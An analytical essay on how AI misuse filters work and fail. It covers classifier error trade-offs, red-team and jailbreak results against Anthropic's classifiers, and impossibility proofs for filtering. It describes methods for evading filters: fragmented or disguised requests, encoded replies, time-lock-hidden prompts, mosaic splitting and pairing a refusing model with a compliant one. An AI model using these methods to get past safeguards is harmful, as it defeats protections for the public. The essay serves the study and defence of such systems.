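
If *π* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, the proportion of blocks that are correct is

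$$\frac{\pi c}{\pi c+(1-\pi)f}$$

When harmful requests are rare, the proportion of blocks that are correct depends far more on *f*, the share of harmless requests wrongly flagged, than on *c*, the share of harmful requests caught. Catching all 100 harmful requests instead of 95 would barely change that proportion. For half the blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 10,500.

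Changing the threshold trades one error for the other. These invented settings of a single filter show what happens to a million requests, again with 100 harmful ones:

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 99 percent, wrongly flags 1 percent) | 99 | about 10,000 | 1 percent |
| Middle (95 percent, 0.1 percent) | 95 | about 1,000 | 9 percent |
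| High (80 percent, 0.01 percent) | 80 | about 100 | 44 percent |

How strict a filter should be depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Annoying a thousand users with mistaken blocks may be justified to stop 95 attempts to build a weapon, but probably not to stop 95 fake articles that the same people could write themselves.

Developers can reduce the trade-off between missing misuse and blocking legitimate requests by running two filters in sequence. The first uses little compute and checks everything. It passes anything suspicious to a more accurate filter, which decides whether to block it. The first filter can then raise many false alarms without inconveniencing users.

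This calculation also uses an average catch rate, which is too high for anyone who has found a wording that the filter always misses.

### Constitutional Classifiers under attack

Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with one classifier to check prompts and another to check outputs. They then hired people for red teaming, which means trying, with permission, to make a system's safeguards fail. They invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and about 183 took an active part. They estimate from usage logs that these participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400.

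The participants had ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on the great majority of questions in a subject. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an answer from an unguarded model. None of the 113 reports had successful answers to all ten questions, although nine had more than six. When the team required full detail, no report had more than five. Participants got many of the successful answers by exploiting the scoring. They either reworded a question until it was nearly harmless or got the model to reply at such length that it covered many points on the marking sheet.

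But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site. A filter that blocks that much ought to be hard to get past, so we can infer little from this result about filters that people would tolerate.

The team's second system was meant to be usable. It covered only chemical weapons, had a longer list of permitted subjects and ran on smaller models. In an automated test using jailbreak techniques kept out of the training data, it cut the attacks' success rate from 86 percent to under 5 percent. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and computing costs by 23.7 percent. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. The test used a fixed collection of attacks, though, and nobody was adapting them to the new filter.

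That changed with a public challenge, also on chemical weapons. According to VentureBeat, it had eight levels and stayed open until 10 February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, another used a nearly universal one, and the other two combined several separate jailbreaks.

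The software developer Simon Willison objected to the target of the earlier bounty, arguing that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues defend the target by imagining a beginner trying to make a weapon, who needs correct, detailed help with many steps in a row and can't tell a good answer from a bad one. In a simple model based on their most successful participant, each step has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them get detailed answers is about 0.6 percent for ten steps and 0.004 percent for twenty.

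The assumption of independence favors the filter, since a method that gets past the filter on one step may well work on the next. The argument is still reasonable for weapons, but it fails for the bank story, which takes only one successful reply, so the same model gives the user a 60 percent chance of success.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues continued to attack the original design and found two general weaknesses. Users could get a request past the prompt filter by scattering it in pieces through harmless material. An answer could also get past the output filter if it was worded to look harmless to anyone who hadn't read the question. Such disguises make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent in one example and 32.3 percent in another. But the size of the drop varied so much that the team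 expected attackers to find disguises that reduced the model's capability less.

Anthropic then built an exchange classifier, which checks each part of the reply together with the conversation that led to it. This was harder to fool but took 50 percent more compute to run, so Anthropic next put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it. In the final version, a probe on the main model's internal activity checks all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent of it to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores. OpenAI also uses two tiers, but its first one only detects whether a conversation concerns a sensitive topic such as biology.

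Red teams attacked all four versions. A weakness counted as high-risk if one method got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Computing cost (original design = 100) | High-risk weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073 percent |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038 percent |
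| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036 percent |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050 percent |

The evidence for a large fall in cost is convincing. If the original design added about 24 percent to the cost of running a model, as the 2025 paper reports, the final version adds less than 1 percent.

The gain in robustness is less certain because it is based on very few events. Testers found 13 high-risk weaknesses in the original design over 695,000 attempts, and one in the final version over 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours. If the final version were as easy to break as the original, there would still be about a 12 percent chance of finding at most one. Four of the testers' methods got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions from the original, after an average of 27 hours' work, but none did so from the final version.

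Cunningham and colleagues present the 0.05 percent refusal rate as a large improvement on the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper. The improvement is smaller in their own table, where their version of the original design refused only 0.073 percent. The final rate, measured on real traffic in December 2025, is still very low, at about 500 refusals per million requests. If 100 of those million requests were harmful, at least 400 of the refusals would be mistakes.

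Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. A month after the paper appeared, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reported an automated attack that got harmful biology answers past Anthropic's classifiers and GPT-5's prompt filter. Developing the attack took $330 and 660,000 queries for Anthropic's classifiers, and $210 and 800,000 queries for GPT-5's filter. It then worked on many questions outside the set used to develop it.

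Almost anyone can afford the attack. The number of queries is a bigger obstacle, because a company that monitors accounts across conversations should notice hundreds of thousands of attempts, many of them blocked. A per-message filter that forces attackers to make many attempts therefore gives the company time to find them, but only if the company does this monitoring.

### Why the design suits weapons better than false news

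A developer can specify in a policy which chemical weapons material is forbidden and use a classifier to detect it in text. Very few people have a good reason to ask a chatbot how to purify a nerve agent, so the developer can block such instructions for everyone with little harm to honest users.

A policy on false news would have to depend on truth and intent, which can't be determined from the text alone. A classifier trained on synthetic examples would learn whatever features happened to distinguish the examples labelled false, such as a sensational tone, and would then miss false stories written in a measured tone.

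The developer could instead forbid something visible in the text, such as any news report that a real bank has failed. A classifier could probably learn that rule well, but it would block reporters, students and press officers along with anyone who wants to deceive. The base-rate problem is worse here than for weapons because the policy itself causes it, so a better classifier cannot reduce it.

Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, which matters less to a propagandist than to someone making a weapon. Disguising a request to get around a model's restrictions may introduce chemistry errors that ruin a synthesis without the user noticing, but a propagandist can see that an article is clumsy and edit it.

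Even weapons filters have trouble with questions at the edge of their subject. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) gives two examples from medicine. Making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom. A classifier can detect that a question concerns a dangerous pathogen but not whether the person asking works on a vaccine. Filters therefore have the same problem with some biology questions as with news, though the two cases differ in degree and in how much harm a single mistake can do.

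### Images and video

Image and video generators also use one filter on the request and another on the result. A prompt filter can refuse to depict certain people or subjects, for instance by blocking politicians' names. It is again a keyword list or a classifier, and it has the same gaps, since a user can describe a person without naming them. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023), a guide from Germany's federal cybersecurity office that was later extended to images and video, notes that these generators often accept pictures as well as text. A filter that checks only the text of a request will miss a face or logo in an uploaded photograph.

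Scanning the finished image avoids that problem because the scan doesn't depend on how the user worded the prompt. A classifier can look for nudity or gore, and other software can compare faces and logos with a stored list. The comparison can catch only faces and logos on the list, which may be why ChatGPT imitated Tagesschau but not the BBC in CORRECTIV's test.

Filtering a video takes many more checks than filtering a single image. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240 frames. If a scanner wrongly flagged one frame in 1,000 and its errors were independent, it would block 21 percent of harmless clips. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so errors tend to cluster and the real figure would be lower. But a developer still can't apply a threshold that works for single images to every frame without adjusting it.

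The third approach is to remove a concept from the model, usually by further training that breaks the link between a name and the images it used to produce. Unlike a filter, this change stays with the model when someone downloads it. But as with refusal training, a user with the weights can undo it, in this case by training the link back in with new pictures. An image generator that accepts pictures may also copy a face from a photograph even if it can no longer draw that face from a name. Video generators usually build on image generators, as Alt and colleagues explain, so a concept removed from the image model may also be missing from the video model, unless the video training restores it.

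Removing concepts from a model does little to prevent fabricated news. A fake Tagesschau post consists of a logo, a typeface, a photograph and a sentence. A model that can't draw the logo can still produce the rest, and the user can paste in the logo with any image editor. Removing the chancellor's face would also stop cartoonists and news illustrators from using the model. Alt and colleagues warn more generally that some risk remains even after a developer takes every countermeasure they list, partly because eliminating it would restrict what the models can do.

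### Filters on the newest models

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers covering cybersecurity and biology. Days later, the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model, and the company disabled both for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a jailbreak. The company and outside testers had spent thousands of hours on red teaming without finding a universal jailbreak, and many users had complained that the filters were too broad. Anthropic added that it doubted perfect resistance was currently possible.

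The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, who had got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to supply code that exploited one. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. Government testers called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The company admitted that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Blocking a known technique this reliably is useful, but the rate doesn't predict how well the classifier will block new ones.

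In biology, by contrast, Anthropic loosened its filters, which had blocked almost all biology questions at launch. It rewrote the policy behind the classifier and in August reported about 85 percent fewer blocks, as Constantin describes, though virology and toxicology remained largely off limits. Many false positives had come from what the policy forbade, so its wording matters a great deal. The 85 percent figure does not show how many of the requests no longer blocked were harmful, so it is unclear whether the filter now misses more harmful requests.

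Fable 5 also makes false positives do less harm. When a filter blocks a request, the system passes it to an older, less capable model instead of refusing. A student with a harmless question still gets an answer, and someone seeking a weapon gets less capable help. The fallback wouldn't prevent misuse in the case of the bank story, because the older model can write that too.

By November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, as its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that "they were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause had already delayed some launches.

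Johnson's article partly merges this decision with another that Amodei announced in the same essay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, explains that the six-week delay applies to training the next model and is meant to improve alignment and make the weights harder to steal. Nolan also reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to work on safeguards, security and related problems, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

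The same miss rate does more damage when the model can do more, so a filter that was good enough for one model may not be good enough for its successor. The release pause therefore doesn't mean that the classifiers had become worse. Fabricated news is different in this respect too, because models have been able to write convincing false articles for years. A better weapons classifier will not stop the next model from writing them.

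## What the impossibility proofs show about filters

Filters keep improving, but computer scientists have proved that, under certain assumptions, no filter can be perfect. These proofs concern a separate filter that checks prompts or outputs, unlike Behavior Expectation Bounds, which concern the model itself. Their relevance to the bank story depends on how well their assumptions fit a real chatbot and a real forger.

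### Programs whose behaviour no filter can predict

A yes-or-no question about texts is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly for every text and always finishes. For example, whether a text contains the word "bank" is decidable. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that whether a program will ever stop running is undecidable. If a program stops, running it will eventually show that, but a program still running after a year might stop the next day or never.

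Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. The theorem applies to what a program does, not to the wording of its code. Glukhov and colleagues applied Rice's theorem to chatbots, which write code that could be malware. If a policy permits some program behaviours and forbids others, no algorithm can sort every program correctly. This limits prompt filters too, because users can paste programs into their prompts.

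No filter can always tell whether a program will delete a user's files. For any program *e*, we could write a new one that first simulates *e* harmlessly and then deletes the files. The new program deletes the files if and only if *e* stops. A filter that was always right about such programs would therefore also determine whether *e* stops, which no algorithm can do for every *e*.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, still unproved, holds that no such number exists. A filter that could certify this program as safe would prove the conjecture. Tests of up to a million steps found no violation, but they can't rule out one at a later step.

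Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues conclude in the published version of *Position* (2024) that whether to censor a text because of its meaning is undecidable. But their proof applies only to texts that describe programs, so it doesn't cover a news article, for example. They also concede that Rice's theorem "does not technically apply" to real systems, which have limited memory and produce outputs of limited length, but they cite malware detection as evidence that judging programs is still hard in practice.

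### When an exact filter exists

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a more general result. Let *B* be the set of forbidden outputs. A filter receives a prompt and an output and must always reach a verdict. Amer and colleagues call it exact if it blocks every output in *B* and passes every other output. They assume that the model can produce every finite text in response to some prompt. Then

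$$\text{an exact filter exists} \iff B \text{ is decidable}$$

If an algorithm decides *B*, the developer can use it as the filter. Conversely, suppose an exact filter exists and someone wants to know whether a text *w* is forbidden. They can run the model on one prompt after another, with different random choices, until it produces *w*, which must happen eventually because the model can produce any text. They then give the filter that prompt and *w*. The filter's answer is correct, so this procedure decides *B*.

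If *B* is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, a developer could correct them with a table of exceptions, and the resulting filter would decide *B*, which is impossible. A filter that blocks everything forbidden can err only by blocking permitted outputs, so it must block infinitely many of them. Using a language model as the filter doesn't change this, and neither does adding randomness, since every randomised filter is wrong at least half the time on at least one output.

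Training the model to produce only permitted outputs doesn't avoid the problem either. No algorithm can list all the safe programs without also listing unsafe ones, so if a model writes only safe programs, there are infinitely many safe programs it can't write.

Amer and colleagues work out what their theorem means for several policies:

| Policy | Can software enforce it exactly? |
|---|---|
| Block any text that contains a phrase from a fixed list | Yes |
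| Block every false statement of arithmetic and no true one | No |
| Block every program that would perform a harmful action, judging from its code | No |
| Stop a running program just before it performs a listed harmful action | Yes, if the software can observe and stop every action |
| Block every message that would lead an ideal follower of instructions to a harmful action | No |

The ideal follower in the last row carries out any program perfectly, with unlimited time and memory. Real readers make mistakes and have limited time and memory, and Amer and colleagues note that the result "is not a theorem about persuasion".

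Blocking actions is more promising than filtering text. If a chatbot can post articles to a company's website, the company can exactly enforce a rule against posting without approval, because software can intercept each attempt to post. A rule against posting false articles would still require judging the text. Blocking actions also doesn't stop a user from copying a false article from the chat window and posting it elsewhere.

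### Limited length and average error

Real chatbots limit the length of their replies, so they can produce only finitely many texts. A complete list of the forbidden ones therefore exists, and a filter could check each reply against it. Amer and colleagues therefore treat limited length as an exception to their theorem. But nobody has the list, because there are far too many possible texts to check. For an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce the right filter for every length limit, but this doesn't show that the filter for any particular limit is impossible or hard to build.

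Pérez-Acle proves a similar result about time. If the policy concerns only a program's first *T* steps, a checker can run the program for *T* steps and answer correctly. But any checker that is always right must take nearly that long on some programs, so a large *T* can make checking impractical.

The theorem also gives no average error rate, because it doesn't account for how often each text occurs. Amer and colleagues show that for any small fraction *δ*, some finite collection of texts accounts for more than 1 − *δ* of all use. A filter that passes the permitted texts in that collection and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden text through and blocks a permitted one less than *δ* of the time. Such a filter exists for every policy, even an undecidable one, although no general method can build it. Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs likewise suggest that the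 hard cases are mostly programs designed to be hard.

Today's filters make far more mistakes than the impossibility proofs require. Llama Guard 4, Meta's open-weight filter with 12 billion parameters, caught 69 percent of unsafe English replies in Meta's own test and wrongly flagged 11 percent of safe ones, according to the model card reproduced in project-free-llama's *Llama Guard 4 12B*. Undecidability can't explain these errors, because an exact filter exists for any finite set of test replies. Better training could still reduce them a great deal.

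A low average error rate is still compatible with serious misuse. If a fraction *α* of uses come from adversaries, each gets a forbidden output past the filter with probability *σ*, and each success costs at least *λ*, then

$$\text{expected loss per use} \ge \alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

If one use in 10,000 is an attack, and each attack has a 50 percent chance of success and does $1,000 of damage when it succeeds, the expected loss is at least five cents per use, or $50,000 per million uses. Amer and colleagues point out that developers would face the same loss even if their policies were decidable.

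### Why the bank story is decidable

An exercise from the University of Illinois, taken from a textbook by Michael Sipser, shows how little decidability can mean in practice. It describes a set whose only member is 1 if people will someday find life on Mars and 0 if they never will. One simple program accepts only 1 and another accepts only 0. One of them is correct, so the set is decidable even if nobody knows which program that is.

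Suppose a policy forbids false reports that a named bank failed on a certain date. There are finitely many banks and, up to the year 2100, finitely many dates, so a complete table of correct answers exists. If reports follow a standard form that a program can read, the policy is decidable and an exact filter exists. But the developer can't fill in the answers for future dates, and may not yet know about a bank that failed this morning.

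In Pérez-Acle's setting, the checker has the full code, the exact rules and unlimited time, so the obstacle is "computational, not informational". The bank story has the opposite problem, because the computation is trivial but the filter lacks a fact it needs. A policy against all false statements would be undecidable because it would include arithmetic, but even if a developer excluded mathematics, the filter would still have no way to check the bank story.

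Meta acknowledges this kind of gap in its model card, warning that judging defamation and false election information may require current facts. It recommends more complex systems where these categories matter most. The bank story doesn't clearly belong to either category, because Meta defines defamation as harming a living person's reputation and limits the election category to electoral systems and processes. Llama Guard 4 might still flag the story as financial fraud, but only if something in the text suggested fraud.

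### Replies with a hidden meaning

Because Rice's theorem assumes unlimited length, Glukhov and colleagues also proved a result for texts of limited length. The proof starts from the fact that encoding a harmful text doesn't make it harmless to someone who can decode it. They argue that a policy forbidding a text *x* must therefore also forbid the encoded version *g(x)* for any user who can reverse the transformation *g*.

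They assume that the model can apply any transformation a user describes, and that the filter has no information about which codes the user can read. Let *Σ<sup>n</sup>* be the set of all texts of up to *n* tokens, and *P* the set of permitted ones. Their theorem is that the policy must permit everything or nothing:

$$P=\Sigma^n \quad\text{or}\quad P=\varnothing$$

For the proof, suppose a policy permits "The library opens at nine" and forbids the bank story. Some transformation swaps these two texts and leaves every other text unchanged. When the model returns the library sentence, it may therefore be giving the bank story to a user who can decode it. The policy must then forbid the library sentence, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any permitted text and any forbidden one.

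The argument relies on treating a user who might know the code as if they do. A filter could instead estimate how likely each reply is to carry a hidden meaning, and block only the suspicious ones. The theorem shows that such estimates can't be certain, but it doesn't rule out a low error rate.

The example also has a practical difficulty, because a decoder can turn one short sentence about a library into a particular 400-word story only if it already contains the story. If the user doesn't have the story, the replies must carry enough information to convey it, as in the earlier argument about two permitted replies. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would usually need a general-purpose code, such as encryption, that works without knowing the output in advance. Text encrypted in the usual way looks like gibberish, so a developer could block it with a rule about form,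 though the rule would also block some legitimate data.

### Why a fixed list is still enforceable

This theorem is compatible with the exact filters that Amer and colleagues allow for banned phrases and limited lengths. Suppose a model can return only A, B or C, and the policy forbids C. A filter that blocks C and passes A and B enforces the policy exactly. If the user and the model agree that A stands for C, the filter still blocks C, but a user who receives A learns what they would have learned from C.

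Amer and colleagues define a policy as a fixed set of strings, while Glukhov and colleagues make it depend on what the recipient can decode. A bank can therefore guarantee that its chatbot returns only 50 approved sentences, but not what those sentences mean to every user.

The theorem also covers only filters that judge the reply by itself. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't apply to filters that consider the prompt and reply together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. They also left out methods that use the model's internal activity. *NeuroFilter* (2026) tested such a method, using linear probes to protect private data. The probes still detected malicious prompts that asked for disguised replies, though with slightly lower confidence. The model has to process the request to answer it, so disguising the reply doesn't remove the request from the model's internal activity.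 But the probes aren't guaranteed to work against every disguise.

Putting the bank story in code helps the user only if the filter would block the plain version. A rule against any report of a real bank failing could block the plain story, and the user might get around that rule by asking for the story in code. If the rule bans only false reports, a plausible story may well pass without a code.

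### Filters with less computing power than the model

Filters usually have far fewer parameters than the models they protect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference can make some harmful prompts impossible for the filter to detect.

Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve, even for someone with many computers. In the original version, from 1996, solving the puzzle means computing

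$$f(n,r)=r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where *n* is the product of two large secret primes. The solver squares *r* a total of *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers don't help much. The creator of the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. With *n* = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, for example, a solver squares ten times and gets 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can reduce the exponent from 1,024 to 4 and compute 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 directly. Real puzzles use numbers so large that finding the primes is impractical.

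Nobody has proved that such puzzles are secure, but cryptographers widely assume it. Given that assumption, take any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, *G*. Ball and colleagues prove that there is a model *M′* and a source of harmful prompts *G′* such that, for every filter *F* that runs much faster than *M′*,

$$\Pr[F \text{ blocks a prompt from } G'] \approx \Pr[F \text{ blocks a prompt from } G]$$

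If the filter wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the innocent prompts, it catches only about 0.1 percent of the harmful ones.

In their proof, Ball and colleagues hide harmful requests in the random numbers that a language model uses to choose tokens. They design a way of choosing tokens that allows those numbers to be recovered from the finished prompt. The source of harmful prompts replaces the random numbers with an encrypted request and a time-lock puzzle whose solution is the decryption key. This data looks random to a filter without time to solve the puzzle, so the prompt looks like any other. The model *M′* recovers the data, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

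Ball and colleagues built the model *M′* for the proof, and it searches its prompts for hidden puzzles in a way no ordinary chatbot would. They admit that *M′* is contrived, but argue that an outside auditor without access to a model's weights can't rule out such behaviour and so needs a filter that works for every model. They also note that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as in 2016, when attackers exploited a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts to steal over $60 million.

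The theorem shows that some models defeat every filter much weaker than the model, but not that all models do. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* goes further and says the results should hold for any filter-based system. It also reports that later research inspired by the proof found a related weakness in several deployed systems.

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of the paper, includes a test of two small open-weight filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. One filter missed 34 percent and the other 79 percent, even without added encryption. These results are evidence that those filters were weak, but they don't test the theorem, because a better filter of the same size might have caught many of the prompts.

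### Stronger filters and filters on outputs

The 2025 version also considers filters with more computing power. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, harmful prompts can get past any filter that can't break the encryption, even one more powerful than the model. The attacker can also use a public key if the model holds the matching private key. Both attacks require a model built to cooperate with attackers. An outside auditor might worry about that, but a company filtering its own model can probably rule it out.

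Rewriting prompts before they reach the model does not fully prevent misuse either. Ball and colleagues connect this defence to watermarking, which hides a signal in a text to identify its source. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, an attacker can use the same technique to hide a harmful request that also survives it. A rewrite that goes beyond that kind of editing might remove the request, but it could also change what an honest user asked for.

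Ball and colleagues' theorem about output filters holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. For any model, there is another model, about equally fast, and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful replies from the first model's harmless ones. The replies again contain hidden puzzles, but these take far longer to solve than the filter can run, and the measure of harm depends on the solution. They think of this measure as the world's eventual verdict on a reply. Their realistic example of harm that is hard to recognise is a business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain kinds of customers. They add that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem is no reason to expect filters to fail in those cases.

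Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must devote at least as much computing power to safety as to capability, and that filters need access to the model's internals. The theorems are a good reason to distrust filters that use little computing power and lack that access, but they don't establish how much computing power a filter with access needs. The probes in Anthropic's 2026 system use the model's internal activity and need very little extra computation. The theorems about outside filters don't apply to these probes, though that doesn't prove the probes catch everything.

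Someone who wants a false story about a bank failure doesn't need a time-lock puzzle, because they can ask for it in the same words as a reporter covering a real failure. Even a filter with a thousand times the model's computing power would need information about whether the bank had failed to tell the two requests apart.

### A proof for a missing fact

A much simpler argument fits the bank story better. Suppose a policy permits the article if the bank has failed and forbids it otherwise. A filter that checks only the text must give the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. If *q* is the probability that the bank has failed, given everything the filter can check, the filter is wrong with probability 1 − *q* if it passes the article and *q* if it blocks it. Its lowest possible error rate is therefore

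$$\min(q,\,1-q)$$

If 60 percent of the articles that the filter cannot tell apart describe real failures, its most accurate choice is to pass them all, which is wrong for the other 40 percent. Unlike the undecidability theorem, this argument gives an error rate for ordinary use, and it holds regardless of article length or the filter's computing power.

A regulator's current list of failed banks would solve the problem for every bank it covers, whereas no amount of data can make an undecidable policy decidable. But the list would lag behind events, as did the web search that Khan and colleagues used, so the filter would block the first true reports of a failure.

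## Building a forbidden result from permitted parts

A filter can block the bank story only if it receives the story whole, even if its list of failed banks is complete and current. A user can keep the filter from receiving it whole by asking for the story in parts and joining them afterwards.

A user could assemble a false report of a bank failure from three texts, each requested in a separate conversation: a short-story scene in which customers queue outside a closed bank, a neutral paragraph on how regulators take over an insolvent bank, and a quotation from an invented official. The user would then put the texts in order, swap the fictional names for real ones and add a headline. Yet a novelist or a teacher might have asked for any of the three texts.

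### The mosaic argument

Glukhov and colleagues call such requests mosaic prompts. They describe a forbidden text *w* as a structure *S* applied to permitted parts:

$$w=S(\{e_1,e_2,\ldots,e_n\})$$

In the example, *e*<sub>1</sub>, *e*<sub>2</sub> and *e*<sub>3</sub> are the scene, the background paragraph and the quotation, and *S* is the order, the real names and the headline. The filter receives each part separately and never receives *S*. It is right to pass each part, because each is permitted, and a more accurate filter would do the same. Unlike in the argument about two permitted replies, the user needs no code. Glukhov and colleagues point out that Isaac Asimov used the same loophole in fiction by having several robots each perform an innocent-looking step in a poisoning.

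A developer could forbid the parts as well, but the user could then ask for smaller ones. This could continue down to single letters, which a useful model has to be able to write.

Splitting a request into permitted parts helps most when the user can assemble the parts but couldn't have made them. The user must know which parts to ask for, and must either know how they fit together or get that from the model. Very small parts are worthless, because anyone who knows which letters to put in which order already has the text.

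The bank story easily meets the first condition because anyone who reads newspapers knows how a news report is structured, but a competent writer could write the parts without a model. For someone trying to make a weapon, the parts may be valuable, but a beginner may not know what to ask for or how to combine the answers.

### Combining a capable model with a compliant one

The parts can come from different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired capable models that refused harmful requests with weaker ones that mostly complied. In one test, the goal was a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The capable model wrote a sound program, which is an innocent task, and the weaker model added the flaw.

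Across 300 cases, Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded, Llama 2 70B alone succeeded in 2 percent, and the two together succeeded in 43 percent. When Llama did both steps itself, its rate rose only to 3 percent, so most of the gain came from Opus's better code. Weak models that were already fairly good at the task benefited less. Mistral 7B, for example, went from 24 percent alone to 50 percent with Opus. GPT-4 judged the programs, so the exact rates are uncertain, but judging errors can't explain a jump from 2 to 43 percent.

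In another test, closer to propaganda, the models were given a reader's past tweets and wrote new ones meant to turn that reader against a politician. The combination of Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus beat either model alone by 5 percent when the tweets targeted one reader and by 33 percent when they had to work on two readers at once. However, GPT-4 simulated the readers, basing them on accounts from a Russian disinformation operation, so the results reflect its guesses about how fictional readers would react.

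These models are now long out of date, but combining models still matters for tasks that are too hard for a compliant model alone.

### Measuring leaked information

A test that asks whether any single reply was forbidden will miss misuse of this kind. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, instead measured how much closer a whole set of replies brought an attacker to a forbidden answer. They had a small model play the attacker and recorded the probability it gave to the correct answer before and after it questioned a larger model:

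$$\text{leakage}=p_{\text{after}}\,\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 counts as 1.98, while a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 counts as 0.02. Both are ninefold increases, but in the second case the attacker still almost certainly has the wrong answer.

The team used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe, and had the same filter check every prompt and reply. The attacker either split each question into harmless-looking ones or used an automated jailbreak, with about six exchanges per attempt. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, leakage on the biology questions was 0.95 for splitting and 0.43 for the jailbreak. If the attacker started with a one-in-four guess, those figures would mean final probabilities of about 81 and 55 percent. The chemistry figures were 0.48 and 0.32,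 a difference that could easily be chance. Splitting also set off the filter less often, about 0.3 times per attempt compared with one to two for the jailbreak.

Glukhov and colleagues also worked out how much less useful a system becomes when it guarantees low leakage. One way to guarantee this is to withhold replies at random. If the most revealing reply could leak 0.5 and the developer allows only 0.05 per reply, the system must give the real reply one time in ten and an empty reply the rest of the time. Honest users who ask related questions also get an answer only one time in ten.

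If the replies are independent, the total leakage over *k* questions can be up to *k* times the limit for one question. Ten questions at 0.05 each could leak 0.5 in total. To keep the same total over 100 questions, the developer would have to lower the limit to 0.005 and answer only one time in 100. The team also proves that any method that limits leakage limits what honest users can learn about closely related subjects. Calculating the most revealing possible reply for a real chatbot would mean considering every question and everything an attacker might already know, so nobody could apply the guarantee as it stands.

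The paper compares this with data privacy. Removing names from a dataset often failed to protect people, because the remaining details could still identify them when combined.

The measure doesn't suit the bank story, which has no correct answer for the user to discover.

### Tests of misuse spread over many requests

Most safety tests use questions that a weak model can answer alone, so they can't show how much a stronger model adds. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept 50 on biology. Weak models usually got these wrong, safety-trained models refused them, and strong models that didn't refuse gave matching answers. An attacker using a weak model could make 12 requests per question to a stronger one.

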